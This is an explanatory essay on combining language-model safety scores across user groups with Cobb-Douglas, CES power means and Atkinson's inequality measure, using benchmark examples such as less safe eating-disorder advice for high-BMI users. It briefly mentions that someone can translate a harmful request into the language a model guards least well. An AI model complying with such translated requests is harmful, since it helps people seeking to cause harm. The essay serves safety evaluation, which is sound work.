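# Combining safety scores across user groups with Cobb-Douglas and CES functions instead of averages

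## Why can a model with a good average safety score still fail one group?

Developers and outside testers measure a language model's safety by giving it a large set of test prompts and counting how often it behaves safely. They usually report the result as a single percentage, but some also run the test separately for different groups of users, such as speakers of different languages or people of different ages. Combining the group scores into one number for the whole model requires an aggregation function, usually the average. Economists use other functions, Cobb-Douglas and CES, when plenty of one thing cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The question is whether these would work better than the average when a model is safe for most of its users and unsafe for some.

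### How a group gets a score

A group's safety rate (s) is the share of its test cases in which the model behaved safely, from 0 to 1. Its harm rate (h) is 1 − s, the share in which the model gave an unsafe response. A model that behaves safely in 700 of a group's 1,000 cases has a safety rate of 0.70 and a harm rate of 0.30. The harm rate counts all unsafe responses equally, regardless of severity.

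The definition of a safe response varies between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts where the response did not help with the harm requested, so a flat refusal counts as a success. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, counts refusals separately. Of its 60,000 responses, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Counting the refusals as safe would raise the safety rate from 50.5% to 68.9%, and counting the ambiguous responses as safe too would raise it to 81.3%.

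Groups' scores are comparable only if the groups face the same questions. *Command A* (2025), the report on a language model for businesses, compares nine languages on one set of prompts. The developers translated the prompts by machine, and human annotators corrected the translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test in ten languages that government AI safety institutes and other public offices, including those of Singapore, Japan and the UK, ran with both AI and human graders.

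To compare groups defined by something other than language, testers can add a description of the user to each question. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum and paired each with 16 short user biographies. Each biography gave two of three facts: race, gender, and a high or low body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). They also asked each question once without a biography, which made 1,649 cases for each of three models. Another AI model graded each response on seven kinds of risk, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The score is the share of the maximum 14 points. It is a graded score rather than a share of safe cases, but it can be used in the same calculations.

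Users with a low BMI got safer responses to identical questions than users with a high BMI. The gap was about 15 points in the models Gemma and GLM and 25 points in Qwen, while gender and race made a difference of less than five points in most comparisons. The overall scores with a biography attached (82.8% for GLM, 79.5% for Gemma, 67.7% for Qwen) don't show the BMI gap. If we assume, as a rough guess, that the biographies mentioning BMI average about the same as the rest, Qwen would score near 80% for low-BMI users and 55% for high-BMI users, and GLM near 90% and 75%. Responses would then be less safe for a high-BMI user of GLM than for a low-BMI user of Qwen, even though GLM is 15 points safer overall.

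A single clinical expert checked the AI grader on 30 of the questions and gave the same label in 74% of cases. Where they differed, the grader was too lenient more often (18% of cases) than too strict (7%), so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The check covered only responses to questions without a biography, so it doesn't show whether the grader is equally lenient for every group. If it isn't, part of a measured gap between groups could come from the grader.

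Other gaps are smaller. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models for help with illegal acts while varying the user's stated identity. In a Chinese legal setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a safety rate 4.2 to 7.2 points lower for elderly users than for young adults (a 95% confidence interval). In an American setting, its rate was 2.7 to 6.5 points lower for non-White users than for White users. The differences between men and women were too small to distinguish from chance.

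### Three ways to average

The common averages differ only in the weight (w) they give each group. The weights add up to 1, and the average is the sum over the groups of w times the group's safety score (s).

Pooling all the test cases weights each group by its share of the cases. Anthropic reports its harmless response rate this way, as one figure for prompts in seven languages. Equal weighting averages the group scores, regardless of how many cases or users each group has. Population weighting weights each group by its share of the people served. Which weights are right is disputed. Blasi and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put equal and population weighting on one scale. They make a language's weight proportional to its number of speakers raised to a power τ, so that τ = 1 weights by population, τ = 0 weights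 all languages equally, and values in between mix the two. *GlobalBench* (2023), a collection of language-technology tests, reports results at both ends of that scale.

Suppose model A has safety rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 across four user groups, and model B has 0.90 for all four. With equal weights, A averages 0.9175 and B averages 0.90, so A ranks first even though it is unsafe in 30% of the fourth group's cases.

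With 1,000 cases per group, Model A gives 330 unsafe responses and Model B gives 400, so A is the better choice if every unsafe response counts the same, whoever receives it. But 300 of A's 330 unsafe responses go to the fourth group, and the average doesn't show this. A model with a safety rate of 0.9175 for every group would get the same score. A would keep its higher average until the fourth group's rate fell to 0.63.

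Pooling makes the ranking depend on how many prompts the tester happened to have for each group. If the tester has 1,000 cases for each of the first three groups and only 100 for the fourth, Model A's pooled score is 0.981. With 3,000 cases for the fourth group, A's score falls to 0.845, and Model B, which scores 0.90 in both tests, ranks first even though neither model has changed.

Population weighting removes that accident but can hide a failure in a small group. If the fourth group is 1% of users, which is a million people for a chatbot with 100 million users, Model A's average is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.9871. The average would have been 0.99 if the model were as safe for the fourth group as for everyone else, so the failure lowers it by only 0.29 of a percentage point. That is smaller than the margin of error Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate without the standing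 instructions of its chat product is 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points. Even if the model were unsafe in every one of the small group's cases, the average would still be 0.98.

Real scores show the same effect in a milder form. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares each model's mean score on 670 English prompts with its mean on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. If each language has the same number of prompts, as those totals suggest, the other three languages average about 0.49, and one of them may be well below that. The ranking of models can also change. Gemini 2.5 Flash is ahead of GPT-4o in English (0.65 against 0.56) but behind it over all four languages (0.53 against 0.57). The effect is small for the top models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 both in English and overall, and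 if the four languages are equally weighted, an average that rounds to 1.00 means that none of them scores below 0.98.

Averages can also hide low scores on tests of ability. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a mathematics benchmark on which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a knowledge test, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average over 91 languages, but at least one other model scored higher in 36 of them. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of those 36.

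### Levels and gaps

People who worry about a failed group often confuse how well the groups fare with how far apart they are. *GlobalBench* separates the two as "utility" and "equity". A third model, with a safety rate of 0.50 for every group, shows the difference. The last column below is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all groups score the same and approaches 1 as the inequality becomes extreme. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies it to languages.

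| Model | Safety rates | Equal average | Lowest rate | Largest gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.9175 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.90 for all four | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Third model | 0.50 for all four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The third model ties with B and beats A on both gap measures. Yet all four groups, including the one with A's lowest score, are safer with A. A developer could also close A's gap entirely by making the model less safe for the first three groups until they also scored 0.70, which would produce a perfect result on both gap measures without making anyone safer.

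Gaps are still worth measuring, because they are good evidence about causes. When a model answers the same question less safely because the user mentions a high BMI, the cause is the user's description, and the model's answers to other users show that it can respond more safely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found lower rates of safe responses in Southeast Asian languages than in English for eight of ten models, which suggests that safety training does not carry over fully between languages. But the level of each group's score is a better measure of how well a model protects people than the gap between groups.

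The phrase "worst case" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the lowest safety rate of any group, called the worst-group score, or the largest gap between two groups. The third model in the table ranks last under the first meaning and joint first under the second.

### The rule that combines the groups

This kind of measurement therefore has two layers. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, called the score within each group the "base metric" and the rule that summarises the groups the "meta-metric". Here the safety rate is the base metric and the aggregation function is the meta-metric. Researchers have argued at length about what a model should get right for each group, but have mostly chosen the meta-metric by habit.

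Safety reports usually average scores across groups, while fairness research usually takes the largest gap between them. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on groups that combine several characteristics, such as older women of a given race, and finds that most of it defaults to the largest disparity without discussing alternatives. It also shows that changing the rule can reverse which of two models looks fairer. Its own analysis deliberately ignores how high the scores are, so a model with equal scores across groups always ranks as the fairest. The combining rules that Lum and colleagues collected from papers and software also measure gaps, so the model with four groups at 0.50 would get the best possible result on every one.

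The average uses the levels of the groups' scores, but it lets high scores for some groups cancel a very low score for another. The worst-group score also uses levels, but it ignores every group except the lowest-scoring one, so a model with rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 gets the same score as a model with 0.70 for every group.

The proposal is to combine the groups' safety rates using the functions that economists use for goods that can only partly replace one another. A high rate for one group would make up for only part of a low rate for another, and the lower the low rate, the harder it would be to make up for. A single setting would control how strict the rule is. The mildest setting gives the ordinary average, the strictest gives the worst-group score, and Model B overtakes Model A somewhere between the two.

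## How do Cobb-Douglas and CES functions combine scores, and when does one zero bring the total to zero?

Economists first used both functions to describe how much a country's factories produce from given amounts of labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). In the spring of 1927 the economist Paul Douglas charted three series for American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922: the number of workers, the stock of capital and physical output. Capital had grown fastest and labour slowest. Output ran between them, a quarter to a third of the way from the labour curve to the capital curve. As Douglas (1967) recalls in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, he asked a mathematician friend, Charles Cobb, for a formula that would measure what each input contributed. Cobb suggested

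output = b × labour^k × capital^(1 − k)

where ^ means "to the power" and b is a constant. The two men fitted the formula to the data and got a k of about 0.75, so 1% more labour went with about 0.75% more output, and 1% more capital with about 0.25% more. If competition pays each input according to what it adds, labour should then receive 75% of the value that manufacturing creates. Separate estimates for 1909 to 1919 put its share at 74.1%.

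The formula is older than Cobb and Douglas's work. Biddle (2012) credits it to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, and Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, also credits the German J. H. von Thünen. Cobb and Douglas's innovation was to estimate it from data. Their colleagues disliked the work, and Douglas remembers two of them recommending that he throw it away.

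A Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily machines can replace workers. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published a formula that lets this vary. They had compared how output per worker rose with wages in the same industries across 19 countries. Under Cobb-Douglas the two should rise in proportion, but output per worker rose more slowly. They worked backwards from this pattern to the function that would produce it, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, traces earlier uses to 1954 and 1956 but credits the 1961 paper with making the function popular. According to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, its effect on economic research was immediate.

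Economists also use the function for consumers. In Rutherford (2002), *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*, quantities of two goods replace the factory's labour and capital, and the result is the consumer's utility, meaning how well off the goods make her.

### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other. Potatoes from two farms are perfect substitutes, because a cook who gets one sack fewer from the first farm needs one more from the second, no matter how few of the first farm's potatoes she has left. Left and right shoes are perfect complements. Nine left shoes and one right shoe make one pair, and a tenth left shoe doesn't make another.

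Most pairs of goods fall between perfect substitutes, such as two potatoes, and perfect complements, such as a left and a right shoe. Someone with plenty of food and one thin coat would give up several meals for a better coat. As her food runs short, she wants more clothing for each additional meal she gives up.

An average lets a high safety rate in one group make up for a low rate in another, as with the potatoes, while the worst-group score does not, as with the shoes. Economists call the worst-group rule a Leontief function, after Wassily Leontief. In production, it describes inputs that work only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per bus. The CES function covers both extremes and the cases between them.

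### The formula and its special cases

For groups with safety rates s₁, s₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the total is

M = (w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + …)^(1/p)

The CES function raises each group's safety rate to the power p, multiplies it by the group's weight, adds up the results and raises the sum to the power 1/p to give the total, M. The last step puts M back on the scale of the original scores. Model B scores 0.90 for all four groups, so its sum is 0.90^p and M is 0.90 whatever the exponent. M is never below the lowest group's score or above the highest.

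The economists' version has two further constants, one for the state of technology and one for how much the output grows when all the inputs double. Safety scores don't need either constant, and setting both to 1 leaves the power mean, which mathematicians had studied well before 1961. De La Grandville (2011), in *A New Property of General Means of Order p*, and Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, both connect the economists' function to the power mean.

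When **p = 1**, the powers disappear and M is the ordinary weighted average. Model A, with rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70, gets 0.9175.

When **p = −1**, each score s becomes 1/s, and M is one divided by the average of these values, which is the harmonic mean. For Model A, the four values of 1/s are 1.010 three times and 1.429 once. They average 1.115, and 1/1.115 is 0.897.

**p approaching 0.** At exactly zero the formula breaks down, because 1/p would mean dividing by zero. But M settles towards a definite value as p gets close to zero. To find it, take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides:

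ln M = ln(w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + …) / p

As p shrinks, each s^p approaches 1. The weighted sum therefore approaches 1 too, and its logarithm approaches 0, so the top and the bottom of the fraction both vanish. L'Hôpital's rule, a standard result of calculus, covers this case: the fraction approaches the ratio of the rates at which the top and the bottom change. The bottom changes at a rate of 1. The top changes at a rate that approaches w₁ × ln s₁ + w₂ × ln s₂ + …, which is the weighted average of the logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives

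M = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …

This is the weighted geometric mean, which is Cobb and Douglas's formula with safety rates as the inputs and weights as the exponents. Model A scores 0.913 at p = 0.5, 0.909 at p = 0.1 and 0.908 in the limit as p approaches 0.

The exponents in this product have to add up to 1. Douglas later dropped that restriction for labour and capital and found that the sum was still close to 1. With safety scores, dropping it would make the total depend on the number of groups. If a tester multiplied the four rates together without exponents, Model B would get 0.90^4 = 0.656, and splitting the same users into eight groups would lower it to 0.430.

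**p approaching minus infinity.** Call the lowest group's score m and take it outside the brackets:

M = m × (w₁ × (s₁/m)^p + w₂ × (s₂/m)^p + …)^(1/p)

For the lowest group, the ratio s/m is 1 and stays 1 at any power. For every other group, the ratio is above 1, so raising it to a very negative power brings it close to zero. Only the lowest group's weight is left inside the brackets, and raising that weight to the power 1/p, which is also close to zero, gives a number close to 1. So M approaches m, the worst-group score. Model A gets 0.797 at p = −10, 0.710 at p = −100 and 0.70 in the limit. The weights have no effect in the limit, so a group with 1% of the users can determine the total just as a group with half of them can.

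Exponents above 1 give uneven scores a total higher than their average. At p = 2, for example, Model A would get 0.926. These exponents are therefore unsuitable for anyone worried about a failed group.

### What one more point is worth

The exponent sets how many points group 2 would have to gain to keep the total unchanged when group 1 loses one point. Economists call this number the marginal rate of substitution.

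It follows from how strongly the total responds to each score. Differentiating the formula shows that a small rise in s₁ raises M by w₁ × s₁^(p − 1) × M^(1 − p) times that rise. For group 2 the expression is the same with w₂ and s₂. Dividing the first by the second cancels the part with M and leaves

marginal rate of substitution = (w₁/w₂) × (s₁/s₂)^(p − 1)

If Model A's fourth group is group 1 and any of its other groups is group 2, the weights are equal and s₁/s₂ is 0.70/0.99, or 0.707. At p = 1 the power is zero, so a point for the fourth group is worth exactly one point for the other group. It is worth 1.41 points under Cobb-Douglas, 2.0 at p = −1, and about 45 at p = −10.

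These rates rise as the group falls further behind. If the fourth group's safety rate were 0.35 instead of 0.70, one of its points would be worth 2.8 points for another group under Cobb-Douglas and 8.0 at p = −1, but still only one under the average. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* to combine scores for things like health, education and income. They use "limited substitutability" to mean that the rate rises as a score falls.

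The elasticity of substitution measures how quickly this happens. Bergstrom defines it using a firm that minimizes its costs. If wages double relative to the cost of machines, a firm with an elasticity of 1 halves its ratio of workers to machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, it cuts the ratio by only 29%, because machines are a poorer replacement for workers. With an elasticity of 0, it cannot change the ratio.

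For safety scores, the elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio s₂/s₁ that goes with a 1% change in the marginal rate of substitution. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

ln(marginal rate of substitution) = ln(w₁/w₂) + (1 − p) × ln(s₂/s₁)

A 1% rise in s₂/s₁ therefore raises the marginal rate of substitution by (1 − p)%. The elasticity of substitution is the reciprocal, 1/(1 − p). It is called constant because it does not depend on the weights or the scores. It is infinite for the average, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum.

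For labour and capital, the elasticity is an empirical quantity that economists have had trouble estimating. Nerlove found that slight changes in the period or the definitions produced drastically different estimates. In *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, written for the US Congressional Budget Office, Miller (2008) still recommended Cobb-Douglas for forecasting because it is easy to use and seems to fit the data, though the good fit may be a statistical artefact. Neither reason applies to safety scores. Factory data can't show how much a failed group should count, so the exponent has to come from a judgement about people's welfare, and Cobb-Douglas's popularity in economics is not a reason to choose p = 0.

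### When a zero is fatal

If a model behaves unsafely in all of a group's test cases, that group's safety rate is 0. Whether the total is then also zero depends only on the exponent, provided the group's weight is above zero.

When p is above 0, a zero from one group does not bring the total to zero. Zero to a positive power is zero, so that group adds nothing to the sum, but the other groups still add to it. If all the others score 1 and the group that scored zero has weight w, the total is (1 − w)^(1/p). Four equally weighted groups with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 get a total of 0.75 at p = 1, 0.5625 at p = 0.5 and 0.056 at p = 0.1.

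At p = 0, any zero makes the total zero, because the Cobb-Douglas function is a product and one of its factors is zero.

When p is below 0, any zero also brings the total to zero. A negative power turns a very small score into a very large number. At p = −1, for example, a score of 0.001 becomes 1,000. As a score approaches zero, the sum grows without limit, and raising that sum to the negative power 1/p brings the total towards zero. At exactly zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so Bergstrom defines the total as zero in that case, which agrees with the limit.

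One zero score therefore brings the total to zero exactly when the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less. A factory with such an elasticity produces nothing if it runs out of either workers or machines. With an elasticity above 1, enough machines can produce something without any workers.

A Cobb-Douglas total falls to zero only when a group's score is exactly zero, so a group with a small weight can score very low and still be nearly ignored. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.01 and a safety rate of 0.01, and every other group scores 1. The model is unsafe in 99% of this group's cases, but the total is 0.01^0.01 = 0.955. If the group's safety rate were one in a million, the total would still be 0.871.

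With a negative exponent, a score near zero lowers the total much more than it does under Cobb-Douglas. In the same example, with the group's rate at 0.01, the total is 0.503 at p = −1 and 0.016 at p = −10. When the exponent is negative, the total can never exceed w^(1/p) times the failed group's score, where w is that group's weight. For a weight of 0.01, that multiple is 100 at p = −1 and about 1.6 at p = −10, while Cobb-Douglas has no such fixed multiple.

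Da Silva Vieira and colleagues show the same effect of zeros in ten invented countries, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 on five indicators. One country scores 0 on both environmental indicators, and another scores 0 on all three social ones. Their averages are 0.47 and 0.40, but under the geometric mean both get zero and tie for last place, which hides that they failed on different indicators. A third country has 0.19 for income and no zeros. Its total falls only from 0.44 under the average to 0.40 under the geometric mean.

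The zeros in that exercise come from the scaling, which gives 0 to whichever country is worst on an indicator, so a country could get a zero for being slightly behind nine very good ones. The paper recommends setting vetoes openly instead of inheriting them from the scale. A safety rate is better here because 0 means that the model gave no safe responses in the group's cases. How much a tester should trust a zero from a handful of cases is a separate, statistical problem.

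### Where the ranking turns

The table applies the five rules to Model A. Model B scores 0.90 under all of them. The last column gives the safety rate A's fourth group would need for the two models to tie, with A's other three groups still at 0.99.

| Exponent p | Rule | Elasticity | Model A's total | Worth of a point for the fourth group, in points for another group | Fourth group's rate for a tie |
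|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | infinite | 0.918 | 1 | 0.630 |
| 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0.908 | 1.41 | 0.676 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.897 | 2.0 | 0.707 |
| −10 | CES | 0.09 | 0.797 | about 45 | 0.811 |
| minus infinity | Minimum | 0 | 0.700 | no limit | 0.900 |

Model A still ranks first under Cobb-Douglas. Replacing the average with the geometric mean lowers its total by only about one point, even though A is unsafe in 30% of the fourth group's cases. Cobb-Douglas therefore doesn't expose a failure of this size.

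The penalty is mild because these functions respond to the ratios between scores, and the fourth group's safety rate of 0.70 is 71% of 0.99. The corresponding harm rates, 0.30 and 0.01, differ by a factor of 30, and a function applied to those would behave differently.

The power mean of any set of unequal scores falls as p falls. Model A's total therefore drops from 0.9175 towards 0.70 and crosses Model B's 0.90 only once, near p = −0.74. At that value of p, the elasticity is about 0.57, and a point for the fourth group is worth about 1.8 points for another. So anyone who uses this family of functions with equal weights and thinks B is the better model must count the fourth group's points at least that heavily.

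That turning point depends on the weights. If the fourth group is only 1% of users and the tester weights by population, Model A's Cobb-Douglas total is 0.9866, against an average of 0.9871, a difference too small for most tests to detect. The harmonic mean gives 0.986, and even p = −10 gives 0.964, still well ahead of Model B. Model B overtakes Model A only when p falls below about −17.5. An exponent that heavily penalizes a low score among four equally weighted groups can therefore penalize it very little when the low-scoring group has a small weight, so readers need both the exponent and the weights to judge the penalty.

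## What does welfare economics say about a model that fails one group?

Welfare economics compares outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others. Its main tool is the social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes based on how well each person or group fares. Any rule that ranks models by their group safety scores, including the average, is a social welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make this point about accuracy in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. A developer who maximizes average accuracy has decided that every correct prediction counts equally, no matter how well the model already serves the person who gets it. That may be the right decision, but it is a value judgement and needs to be defended.

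### One formula with two meanings

The CES function, which economists use to describe how a factory's inputs combine into output, also appears in welfare economics. *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function* (Sattinger, 2017) uses it to combine people's utilities into a measure of social welfare.

In a factory, a low elasticity of substitution means one input can't easily replace another. Suppose a factory's output is the square root of the product of its numbers of workers and machines. With 100 of each, it makes 100 units, and one more worker adds about 0.5. With 100 workers and 400 machines, one more worker adds about 1.0, because the extra machines make each worker more productive.

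Making a model safer for English speakers doesn't usually make it safer for Bengali speakers. In welfare economics, Cobb-Douglas and CES functions give a gain more weight when it goes to someone worse off.

This second meaning doesn't depend on the first. For any p other than zero, the sum

w₁ × s₁^p / p + w₂ × s₂^p / p + …

ranks models in the same order as the power mean M. (At p = 0, ln s takes the place of s^p / p.) One more point for a group raises this sum by an amount that depends only on that group's own weight and score. A tester can therefore rank models by the power mean without believing that one group's safety contributes to another's.

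Sometimes one group's safety does depend on another's. Someone who wants help with a crime can translate the request into whichever language the model guards least well, so a weakness in one language puts everyone at risk. Bad vaccination advice to one group can spread disease to others. A model that interprets between a doctor and a patient has to be safe in both languages for the consultation to be safe. In such cases, choosing the exponent is partly an empirical question about how much one group's protection depends on another's. The case of translated requests matters most in practice, because many safety tests, including Anthropic's harmless response rate, consist of harmful requests. For those tests, the lowest language score deserves attention whatever share of users speaks the language. But when the user is the person at risk, as with the eating disorder advice that varied with body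 mass index, the exponent's welfare meaning applies.

### Atkinson's measure

The British economist Anthony Atkinson established the power mean in the study of inequality. In *On the measurement of inequality*, Atkinson (1970) imagined an independent judge looking at an unequal distribution of incomes. The equally distributed equivalent is the income that, if everyone had it, the judge would consider just as good as the unequal distribution. If the judge dislikes inequality, it is lower than the average income, because she would give up part of the total to have the rest shared equally. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, as Aaberge and colleagues (2017) point out, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

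Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, and Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, set out the calculation. With safety rates in place of incomes, it has three steps:

1. Give each group's rate s the value s^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), where ε (epsilon) is the judge's inequality aversion. At ε = 0, every point has the same value. The higher ε is, the faster the value of a further point falls as s rises.
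2. Take the weighted average of these values.
3. Find the single rate that has this average value.

The third step undoes the first, which gives the power mean with p = 1 − ε. So M is the equally distributed equivalent, and the inequality aversion ε is 1 − p. This is 0 for the average, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 2 for the harmonic mean.

At p = −1, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of 2, Model A's equivalent is 0.897. A judge with that aversion would consider Model A as good as a model that scores 0.897 for every group, even though the second model's average is two points lower. She prefers Model B, which scores 0.90 for every group. A judge with an aversion of 1 prefers Model A, because its equivalent is then 0.908.

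Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − M_p/M_1, the share of average performance that the judge would give up to make the groups equal. For Model A at p = −1, it is 1 − 0.897/0.9175, or about 2.2%. The index is 1.1% under Cobb-Douglas, 13% at p = −10 and 24% under the minimum.

Rearranging the index gives M_p = M_1 × (1 − index), which separates the level of the scores from their inequality. A safety report could print the average (0.9175), the inequality index (2.2%) and the equivalent (0.897). The index should not appear alone because, like other gap measures, it does not measure how high the scores are.

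Atkinson explained the aversion parameter by imagining a judge who moves money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. The higher the judge's aversion, the more she will let leak out before she considers the transfer no longer worthwhile. In Creedy's example, one person has twice the other's income. A judge with an aversion of 1 would take a dollar from the richer person as long as at least 50 cents reached the poorer one. With an aversion of 0.2, she would tolerate a leak of only 13%. For Model A, a judge with an aversion of 2 would tolerate a leak of about half in a transfer to the fourth group.

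### The axioms behind the power mean

Atkinson chose his formula partly because it was convenient. A stronger reason to use it would be that reasonable requirements lead to it and to nothing else. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, proves a theorem of this kind. It starts from five axioms that economists have used for decades:

- **Monotonicity.** If one group's score rises and no other group's falls, the total rises.
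- **Symmetry.** Swapping two groups' names, along with their scores and weights, changes nothing.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the scores can't cause a sudden jump in the ranking.
- **Independence of unaffected groups.** If a group has the same score under two models, that score has no influence on which model ranks higher.
- **Independence of scale.** Multiplying every score of both models by the same number doesn't change which model ranks higher.

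Together these axioms leave only rules that rank models by a weighted sum of powers or of logarithms. Cousins adds two axioms that fix the total as well as the ranking. If every score doubles, the total must double, and if every group scores 1, the total must be 1. Only the power mean satisfies all seven axioms. Its total is on the same scale as the scores, so a reader can compare the fourth group's 0.70 directly with Model A's total of 0.897.

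The seven axioms still allow any exponent. To limit it, Cousins uses the transfer principle of the economists A. C. Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Dalton began his 1920 article *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* by observing that most people thought less inequality would be desirable but disagreed on how to measure it. The principle requires only that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse.

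Groups can't transfer safety to each other as they can money, but a tester can compare Model A with a variant that scores 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.71. Both average 0.9175. At p = −1, the variant's total is higher, 0.8991 against 0.8971. At p = 2 it is lower, 0.9253 against 0.9261, which violates the principle. The variant's total is lower at every exponent above 1, so p has to be 1 or less. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter version in which the transfer has to raise the total. That also excludes the average, because transfers don't change it.

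Anyone who rejects the power mean must reject at least one axiom. A critic who cares about the groups' relative positions would drop the independence of unaffected groups. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, notes that slightly different axioms lead to the rules behind the Gini coefficient, which weight scores by rank. With three groups, such a rule could give the lowest score a weight of one half, the middle score one third and the highest one sixth.

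Suppose model A scores 0.70 and 0.90 for two of the three groups, and model B scores 0.75 and 0.81 for the same two. If the third group scores 0.99 under both models, A wins by 0.815 to 0.810. If the third group scores 0.60 under both, B wins by 0.685 to 0.683. The third group's score determines which model wins, even though it is the same under both. Someone who thinks fairness is about relative position can accept this, but it would be hard to explain to the two groups that the choice does affect.

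Independence of scale is more doubtful for safety rates, and of the five standard axioms, it is the one a critic of the power mean has most reason to drop. For incomes, it means the ranking can't depend on whether economists count in dollars or cents. A safety rate has no such unit, and it can't go above 1. Halving rates of 0.99 and 0.70 raises the harm rates from 1% and 30% to 50.5% and 65%, and a tester might not rank two models the same way after a change like that. Without this axiom, she could replace s^p with any other increasing curve, such as one that is steep below 0.95 and nearly flat above it. Cousins also proves a corresponding theorem for harms, and its rankings generally differ from those for safety rates.

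Creedy mentions two further objections. A judge might not welcome a gain that goes only to the richest person, which contradicts monotonicity. She might also think that a transfer from the richest person to the second richest does not reduce inequality, since the top two would then be further from everyone else.

### The case for adding up

The best defence of the average comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose someone has to choose between Model A and Model B without knowing which of the four groups she will belong to, with an equal chance of each. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi argues that a rational person in this position would rank outcomes by the arithmetic mean of everyone's utility, because that mean is her expected utility.

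A safety rate is a probability, so the argument applies to it directly. Someone who asks one question has a 91.75% chance of a safe answer from Model A and a 90% chance from Model B. A tester who ranks B first gives this person a higher chance of harm for the sake of equality between groups.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem about combining preferences under uncertainty. Kinney (2025) uses it in *Aggregating Measures of Accuracy and Fairness in Prediction Algorithms* to argue for a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness measures. Kinney imagines one agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries over the results, the lotteries should also rank equally overall. The theorem then implies that the overall score must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Kinney's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether convicted defendants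 will reoffend. One of the fairness measures is the gap between groups in the rate of one type of error, which is nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for other defendants.

This doesn't settle the matter for groups of users, because the theorem adds up utilities, not raw scores. Kinney leaves the shape of the utility functions open and suggests a logarithm for someone who cares little about improvements above a certain level. A weighted sum of logarithms ranks models exactly as Cobb-Douglas does. So we can't use the theorem to choose between p = 1 and p = 0 without specifying how a group's well-being depends on its safety rate. For a single question, the relation is a straight line. But if someone asks hundreds of questions about an eating disorder, each unsafe answer might do more damage than the last. Her well-being would then fall faster and faster as the safety rate fell, which favours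 an exponent below 1 even if we only want to add up well-being.

The theorem's premise is also open to dispute. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve object that what matters is how people fare after the uncertainty is over. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a coin toss gives one of two users a score of 1 and the other 0, while the alternative gives both slightly less than 0.5 for certain. Each user's expected score is slightly higher with the coin toss, so adding up expected scores favours it, although it always leaves one user with 0.

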